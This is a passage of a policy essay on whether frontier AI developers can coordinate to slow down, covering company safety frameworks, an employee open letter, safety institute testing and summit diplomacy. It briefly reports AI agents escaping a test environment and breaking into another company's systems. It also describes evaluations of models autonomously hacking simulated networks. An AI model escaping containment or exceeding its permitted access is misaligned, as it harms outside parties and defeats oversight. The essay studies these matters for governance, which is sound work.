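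Anthropic's account of what had worked is better evidence for coordination. The company had hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic's promise to pause was unconditional at the time. But the others copied the practice of publishing a framework, which was a far smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been.

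### Reports of belief or excuses

Critics' simplest objection is that a promise with an exception for competition fails when it is needed, since competition is the main reason a company would want to break it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same period, went further and concluded that the framework itself "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, the clause about rivals hardly matters, because OpenAI would seldom need it.

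Anthropic could also be accused of hypocrisy. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company warned in June 2026 that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

A developer stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt would warn against a race while taking part in it, so doing both isn't necessarily hypocritical. But Aumann's objection applies here too, because a developer that simply wanted to win, and to have its rivals slow down, would do the same.

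The critics have a stronger argument based on the 2023 policy itself. Anthropic foresaw that its safety measures might fall behind, promised to pause if they did, and planned its finances around a possible pause. When the company found in 2026 that the strictest safeguards might be out of reach, it changed the policy, even though this was the kind of situation in which it had promised to pause.

On the other hand, a company looking for an excuse could have found a quieter one. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest risk levels largely undefined, and could have defined them so that it would easily comply. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it published the stricter standard next to its own weaker plans and promised regular risk reports that would address the gap between them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British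 research centre, also points out that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because it would then have to pause. A weaker promise could therefore lead to more honest reports. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic's models from these, but they would have less evidence of whether it would ever stop.

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is a useful test because the company's announcement set no condition on what competitors did. OpenAI slowed down after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and a coming model called Astra showed signs of a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August.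 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

This is some evidence that leading developers will sometimes slow down alone, and that the rival clauses don't fully describe their behaviour. But it was an easy case, because the danger was to OpenAI's own systems and reputation, the most definite pause lasted two weeks, and the framework already required safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities. A year-long pause over a danger that would mostly fall on others would be a much harder test.

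Companies probably worded some of these clauses to give themselves an excuse, especially where a company is the only judge of its own exception. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted conditions that would make its clause embarrassing to use, or why Anthropic drew attention to the gap in its own policy. The clauses also don't show how pessimistic the companies were. A company that saw only a 5% chance of a rival racing might still want an exception, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Abandoning a promise altogether suggests more pessimism than adding an exception to it.

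### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces most of it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human control, and wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the frontier. They wanted the ability to slow down together but did not call for an immediate pause.

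akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later. The Decoder names Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders among them, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

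Anthropic's employees supplied 533 of the first signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Only 18 came from all other employers, including xAI and every Chinese developer. The statement is good evidence of demand for joint restraint inside three or four American companies, but almost no evidence about the rivals those companies say they fear most.

Axios called the situation the classic prisoner's dilemma because whoever slows down alone risks defeat, but that is also true in a stag hunt. The statement doesn't show which game applies, because the signatories didn't say whether their companies would be tempted to race once the others had stopped.

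Even so, the employees' statement adds to what company leaders have said. A leader who wants to pause depends on staff and investors, and more than a thousand staff have now said publicly that they want the option to pause. Because most of them signed by name, people at each company can see who agrees with them at the others. Summits are supposed to create this kind of common knowledge, but here employees produced much of it themselves.

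The request also suggests that its signatories didn't think the companies' existing promises were enough to rely on. They wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for pacing, more than two years after companies promised at Seoul to stop if risks became intolerable.

Company leaders had been moving the same way. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the July statement's language. Amodei called for pacing in September. In a letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three new state AI laws, among the strongest in the country, urged the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

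### Measuring what companies expect

All of this evidence is indirect. A clause shows that a company has considered that a rival might race, and a signature shows that the signer would like everyone to slow down. Neither shows how likely a developer thinks its rivals are to keep their promises, and that probability has to exceed the critical belief before restraint is its better choice. Surveys or forecasts that measure this probability directly are hard to find and may not exist.

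The closest survey evidence concerns what companies should do. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts that predates the Bletchley summit. In it, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but they could all have held that view while expecting no company to act on it.

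In September 2026, Pachocki both expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This is one person's view, his company had just slowed down itself, and his statement doesn't separate what he predicts from what he wants.

A simple survey could directly measure how much developers trust one another. Researchers could ask senior staff at each developer how likely a named rival is to delay a model that crosses the rival's own safety threshold, and how they think the rival's staff would answer the same question about them. If staff trust their rivals more than those rivals realise, publishing the results could make joint restraint easier to reach.

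## The network of AI safety institutes

Governments have set up AI safety institutes that could help developers hold back together even if they distrust one another's promises. If an institute tested each new model and published its finding, developers could use the finding as a correlating device, all holding back after "danger" and going ahead after "clear".

A safety institute's warnings could coordinate developers only if four conditions were met. The institute needs access to a model before release, because a later warning can't prevent the release. Its tests must be comparable, so that "danger" means the same for OpenAI's model as for Google's. It must publish the results, or a developer won't know whether its rivals have seen them. And developers must know in advance how each of them will respond to a warning.

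### Advisers without power over releases

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, turning a temporary government taskforce on frontier AI into a permanent body. The United States announced one the same week and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither institute could block a model's release, and the British one said in early 2024 that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. This was a sensible limit for a new body that relied on companies' goodwill, but it left nobody with a duty to act on a bad test result.

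At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. They planned to make their institutes' technical work compatible and, where appropriate, to share information about models' capabilities and risks. By the time the network met in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy, which had agreed to the Seoul statement, took part only through the EU. The network's mission statement covered research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries with fewer resources, but not joint decisions on how to respond to a dangerous model.

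### Comparable tests

The network's joint exercises were mostly about how to test.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages, on Llama 3.1 405B | Small differences in method can change the results |
| Early 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, on models from Mistral AI and Google | Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated grading needed human checks |
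| Mid-2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks | Settings such as the number of attempts allowed affect the outcome |

The first two exercises used models that were already public, so they couldn't have warned anyone before a release. They were still useful preparation, because a warning system can fail when its tests disagree.

Suppose two developers' models are either both dangerous, which happens 30% of the time, or both safe. A different institute tests each model. Each institute is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer told that its model is dangerous can be about 74% sure that its rival has been told the same. That is enough for it to hold back under the payoffs in the original table, where the critical belief is two thirds. If each institute is right only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 58%, and a developer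 does better to ignore the warning. A single test of the same quality, with a public result that applies to both models, would avoid this problem because each developer would know that its rival had received the same result.

Agreement on methods has come slowly. The network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members met in Seoul that month and were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

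A single institute that tests several companies' models can provide comparable results sooner. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute concluded that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. This comes close to a shared warning, because both companies and everyone else could see that more than one developer's models posed the danger.

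### Access before release

At Bletchley, governments and leading developers had agreed on testing before release but had not settled the practical details. Companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen to the results. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute any early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Developers also faced the stag hunt again on a small scale, because one that submitted to a slow test while its rivals did not would have fallen behind.

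Access improved within months. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes published their findings about four weeks after the Claude model came out and two weeks after o1 did. The developers could therefore use the results in deciding whether to release, at a time when their rivals did not have them.

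By May 2026 the American centre had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the government had renegotiated the earlier two, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

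Access is therefore the condition the institutes have come closest to meeting. It is still voluntary, and it is incomplete because Meta and the Chinese developers are missing from the American list. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful results.

### Public findings and private ones

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) explains that companies and countries tend to underinvest in safety because they bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. A published test result is a public good because anyone can read it and reading it doesn't use it up. A confidential result shared among a few officials is closer to what economists call a club good, which also isn't used up but is open only to members.

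Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state may supply a public good alone if its own benefit is large enough. So Britain could pay for tests whose warnings would help the whole world, without waiting for the rest of the network. But spending more on testing can't make developers expect one another to act on the results.

The American findings have become much harder to see. NIST said its agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A classified finding might lead one company to fix its model, but its competitors would not know about the warning.

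The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 3 August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The government had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). There may be good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. But those reasons apply less to the rule for responding to a test result, which developers would need to know.

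The American centre has also lost some of its independence. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026)). In October, the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

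A government can have good reasons to want its testers close to decision-makers, but a foreign developer could see a warning from a body that reports to the White House as industrial policy. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have proposed minimum standards of independence for outside evaluators who work inside companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on what they find. These conditions are meant to protect evaluators from the companies they assess, and the American centre's troubles suggest that public evaluators need similar protection from their own governments.

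### China's absence

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member, although in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

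Western institutes can test some Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, because companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download them. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones. But testing a model after its release can't support joint restraint before release, and a comparison by a rival government gives Chinese developers little reason to follow its advice.

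The network can do only so much, even for American developers, because their Chinese rivals have never agreed to act on its warnings. China might not have to join the network to change this. Developers in both countries can read a British report, and it might be enough for both groups to promise to act on the same published test, but they have made no such promise.

### New names and stated missions

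All three bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

| Body | Earlier mission | Mission after the change |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, AI Security Institute since February 2025 | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Focus on serious risks to security, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| US AI Safety Institute, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 | Advance AI safety across national security, public safety and individual rights | Serve as industry's main contact in government, test for national security risks and resist burdensome foreign rules |
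| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed in December 2025 | Cooperate on the science of AI safety | Improve the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI |

The British government wanted the institute to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change. The American government was more hostile to the earlier approach. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

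The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains neither "safety" nor "security". In its account of the July 2026 meeting, the British institute linked evaluation to trust in AI and its adoption. A government that wants to speed up AI can share those aims.

The British institute's work changed less than its name. It had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start, and it continued to do so with harder tests after the change. It also added a team on criminal misuse. The new name describes its priorities better than the old one did, because studying bias had never been its main purpose.

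The American case is harder to judge. The centre had wider access than its predecessor, with agreements with five major developers in 2026 compared with two. But its new purpose included helping American companies against foreign regulation, and its research was later no longer public. A developer outside the United States would have had more reason to treat a finding from the original institute as a neutral warning than one from the centre.

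The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change fits President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Frequent renaming makes coordination harder even when the staff carry on as before, because a focal point depends on people recognising it.

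The reframing may also have helped the network survive. Governments with very different politics can agree to measure the dangers of hacking and weapons, and the United States was still a member in July 2026. A narrower network that includes the United States could be more useful than a broader one without it, if someone acts on its findings.

### The finding of 1 December 2026

The British institute's latest major test meets more of the four conditions than most earlier tests. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted weak point for the model to find.

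The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
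| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both models did original security research along the way, testing their own ideas and making or fixing the tools they needed. No model had done this in the institute's earlier simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do without safeguards, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

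The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second criterion.

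Another evaluator, Irregular, obtained a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category. The two evaluators' results are compatible because their tests measured different things, but a developer that wanted to go ahead could still choose the more reassuring one. A warning system therefore needs an agreed test.

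### Whether anyone had to respond

The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI, which itself rated the model Critical, released it soon afterwards, and the institute published its findings about two weeks after the launch. The institute had done much the same with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported the institute's findings on that model on 29 September. In both cases the findings became public too late for rivals to coordinate a response before release.

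The December finding had no consequences under any rule that applied to all developers. The Frontier Commitments and California's law both let each company set its own limits. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model, but the requirement depends on the company's own rating, not the institute's. Anthropic and Google had no duty to pause or retest their models. The institute had not yet run the same test on other companies' models, though it expected to. The public advice that followed came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their defences. This advice was for possible victims of an attack, not for developers.

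This doesn't make OpenAI's release an example of racing. The company had slowed some of its training in August and added safeguards for Astra. In one set of OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those safeguards keep the danger below a stated limit, the release is consistent with restraint. The British testers had turned the safeguards off, so their test can't show whether the safeguards do this.

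The finding still had some value for coordination. A rival might have suspected OpenAI of exaggerating its model's abilities for publicity, and an outside test makes that much less plausible. But a public measure of a model's danger also shows how capable it is, and a competitor could respond by trying to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks once they know where they stand, which is a reason to worry about this. Whether a published warning slows developers or speeds them up may depend on whether they have already agreed how to respond to it.

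### A response agreed in advance

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that safety frameworks share this weakness. They can control releases well within one company, with clear triggers and named people in charge, but they contain little about how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups would either be discussing their options for the first time or acting without knowing how the others reason.

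The AI institutes have begun work on shared measurements, but Mengesha's comparison with public health shows that they have no equivalent of its duty to report outbreaks. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, so every government receives the same warning and knows that others have it too. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying incidents, so they do not have to agree during an emergency on what an alarm means.

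He also draws on experiments in which groups must contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players don't know where the threshold for disaster lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player becomes less confident that the others will pay. Developers with different and often vague risk thresholds face a similar problem.

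His remedy is a public registry of responses to possible crises. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. A large enough bond, like a large enough penalty, would make a promise informative.

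Mengesha designed the registry mainly for emergencies, but it could also set out how developers would respond to the institutes' warnings, which now lack a response. Each developer could file a plan stating that, if an institute confirmed a Critical rating, it would delay any comparable model until the model's safeguards had passed a second test. If rivals could read the plans, they would know what to expect of one another before a warning came.

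Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, since vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a badly set trigger could cause false alarms and create pressure to relax the rules. He treats Anthropic's former exception for careless rivals as a partial example of what he wants because it was public and conditional, but points out that it specified when Anthropic would do less without specifying how the company would help contain the danger.

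Some governments have moved towards the publication half of this scheme. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed the day before testing of GPT-6.2 Astra began, nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. They also recognised the network's role in making results more comparable. Only four of the network's ten members signed (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), and the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help, so they have yet to negotiate how to respond to a dangerous test result.

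## Governments that withdrew or changed the subject

A developer that expects its rivals to hold back is partly relying on governments to question, legislate against or at least embarrass a careless rival. From January 2025 the American government largely stopped providing this support, and the summits' hosts turned to other subjects. If the expectations formed at Bletchley and Seoul were fragile, companies would likely have shown less restraint soon afterwards.

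### A new policy in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Biden had signed it two days before the Bletchley summit. Its provisions included developers sharing safety information about their models with the government, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled together, many on subjects such as immigration, climate and racial equity. He gave no AI-specific reason in that document.

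Three days later he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

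Only one country can dominate. For a government that values its lead for its own sake, the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 towards 5. The new policy may therefore have changed the payoffs as well as what others expected of the United States. But the order also lists human flourishing and national security as the purposes of dominance, and a government with those aims could still prefer joint restraint if it thought the technology dangerous enough.

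### The Paris summit

The French government had chosen the summit's theme before Trump took office. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as the adoption of AI, and describes a host that wanted optimism and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called leadership in AI "up for grabs" and described plans for €200 billion of European investment, and neither leader proposed restraint.

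Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Their six priorities ranged from access to AI in poorer countries to its effects on jobs and the environment. On frontier AI, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready for this meeting, but the statement doesn't mention thresholds.

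The Frontier Commitments had also made the Paris summit the deadline for safety frameworks. CSIS found that many of the companies had complied, but none presented its framework at the event. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. Presenting the frameworks would have taken almost no effort, since the documents already existed. With rivals in the audience, it could have made a dozen companies' promises common knowledge in one afternoon.

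On 11 February, JD Vance, the American vice president, told the leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that holding back would alter the future of the American project itself. He argued that when large incumbents ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbents. Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

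Vance's speech was bad news for anyone hoping for joint restraint, and it was more believable than a promise of restraint would have been. By Aumann's reasoning, a player that means to race has a reason to hide its plans, so one that announces them must have some other purpose. Vance's purpose was fairly clear from the rest of the speech, much of which attacked European rules on online content and data protection and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He was addressing European regulators and American businesses, but his words also reached developers in China.

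He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the same summit that his country was willing to work with others on AI security, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Aumann's objection applies fully to an offer like Zhang's, which is easy to make.

### Two refusals with different reasons

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The Law Gazette reports that the American government gave no reasons, but CSIS reports that it objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerned restraint, and the statement contained very little of it.

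The British government explained its refusal to sign. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little about AI's challenge to national security. Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and she said it still intended to legislate on AI. On the day of the refusal, Downing Street had told reporters that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025)).

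Britain's stated complaint was that the statement did too little. The Future of Life Institute also found the text vague and unambitious, so it urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Whether a government signed in Paris was therefore a poor measure of how much it feared frontier AI.

Others doubted Britain's explanation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The headline also shows the difficulty Britain had created for itself, because it put the host of the Bletchley summit beside a government that had just dismissed that summit's agenda. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised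 the decision the same day. Policy staff at the developers could find each government's separate reasons, but it was the shared refusal that everybody knew everybody else had seen.

### New Delhi and the export controls

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, recorded 600,000 participants. Its closing declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it (Fortune, 2026). The United States, Britain, China and Russia were among its supporters (ThePrint, 2026). The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is organised around seven "chakras", or pillars, and starts from the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. It still includes security, but as a means to adoption, describing secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits"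 (quoted in Daily Sabah).

Companies also made promises at New Delhi. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian developers as participants in what it calls the New Delhi Frontier Commitments. The participants promised to produce evidence of how people use AI in practice and to improve the evaluation of models in more languages (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026)). Neither promise requires a company to hold back a model. The promises were easy to agree on and didn't need a summit to solve a coordination problem, because a developer can publish usage data without worrying about whether its rivals will do the same. They also had nearly the same name as the Seoul promises, which made the older ones harder to recognise.

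The New Delhi declaration's list of supporters is more informative than its text. The American government refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, so it objected to particular subjects rather than to summits themselves. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because it had rejected the Paris statement for lacking practical clarity and a year later supported a declaration with no concrete commitments. Britain may have wanted good relations with the host or regretted the reaction to its earlier refusal, but the change makes its stated reason in 2025 less convincing.

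The United States seems to have been warier of putting its name to a shared account of the dangers, since it was not listed among the countries on the 2026 International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. Its absence may have a mundane explanation, and is much less public than refusing to sign a statement in front of other leaders. But it still removed a fairly easy way for the American government to show developers elsewhere that it took the same risks seriously.

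In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. It used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, and Vance had promised in Paris to safeguard American AI from theft and misuse. The order therefore fits a policy of treating frontier AI as a national asset. It also suggests that the US government had not given up on controlling developers.

But an order like this does little to encourage joint restraint. Officials decided case by case, so other developers had no rule for predicting when a rival would have to stop. The order may also have drawn more countries into the race. Those that rely on American models learned that the US government could cut off access to one at short notice, which gives them a reason to fund their own.

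### Three ways to weaken an expectation

These events could have undermined restraint through three different mechanisms, each of which should have left its own traces in what companies did.

When a prominent government stops supporting restraint, developers can lose confidence that their rivals will hold back. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back if Washington supports restraint and 50% likely if it doesn't. While the developer sees an 80% chance that the support will last, it can be 70% confident in its rival, just above the two-thirds confidence it needs to hold back itself. When the support ends, its confidence drops to 50% and racing becomes the better choice. Because every developer watches the same government, restraint should have weakened quickly and at several companies at once.

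Hosts can also keep a forum going but change its goal. Developers might then go on testing their models and following their own rules, but they would stop using the forum to show this to each other, and any new promises would follow the new theme. Restraint would weaken later, as companies became less sure what their rivals were doing.

The third mechanism is the fading threat of regulation. If companies made their promises to avert laws, they should cut back on them first where the threat has faded most, and still appear to keep them where lawmakers are active.

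| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | Anthropic adds a rival clause |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and adopts a policy of dominance | – |
| February 2025 | The United States and Britain refuse to sign in Paris | Four more companies join the Frontier Commitments, and most of the frameworks promised at Seoul appear |
| April 2025 | – | OpenAI adds a rival clause |
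| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Anthropic publishes a framework for complying with California's law |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |

The evidence for the first mechanism is weak. OpenAI added its rival clause two months after the Paris summit, about when one would expect a reaction, but the clause concerns unsafe releases by other developers, not American policy. Anthropic had added a similar clause before the presidential election. The Frontier Commitments also did not suddenly collapse, and the four companies that joined late, two of them American, did so two weeks after Trump made dominance official policy.

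One reply is that the companies had already adjusted. The Conference Board notes that the repeal was signalled during the presidential transition, and a source close to the Paris organisers told PYMNTS that the American refusal was expected. If the companies had lowered their expectations in November 2024, they would have learned little from the events of the next few months. That is possible, but it makes the claim much harder to test, because the loss of confidence could have happened at almost any time.

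The second mechanism fits what happened better. In Paris, companies that had kept a promise about safety chose not to talk about it, and in New Delhi they made promises about usage data and languages. Each host got announcements that matched its theme. However, the observation about Paris comes from one analyst, and companies had commercial reasons to promote their products at an event full of investors, whatever it was called.

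As for the third reading, the threat of federal regulation did recede, and Anthropic named the turn against regulation as one of its reasons for dropping its promise to pause. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted the EU's code of practice after Vance had criticised European regulation in front of Europe's leaders. The regulation reading would predict this, since the companies were preparing for binding duties under European law. But it can also account for the opposite. It predicts less voluntary restraint when laws become unlikely and also when they arrive, since a company then has nothing left to avert, so very little that companies did in these two years could refute it.

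### Whether the withdrawal was to blame

Three facts count against blaming governments for the loss of restraint. The first is that most of the frameworks written after Seoul appeared in the month of the Paris summit, after the change of policy in Washington. This timing rules out an immediate effect on publication, but little else. The companies had been working towards a public deadline for nine months, and publishing a nearly finished framework was easier than explaining why it was missing. A government's withdrawal would be more likely to affect what companies did afterwards, when no further deadline was approaching.

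American states also kept legislating, and California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier developers. For a company in San Francisco, the threat of regulation therefore mostly shifted from the federal government to the state government. Trump's December 2025 order against state laws suggests that the federal government also took that threat seriously.

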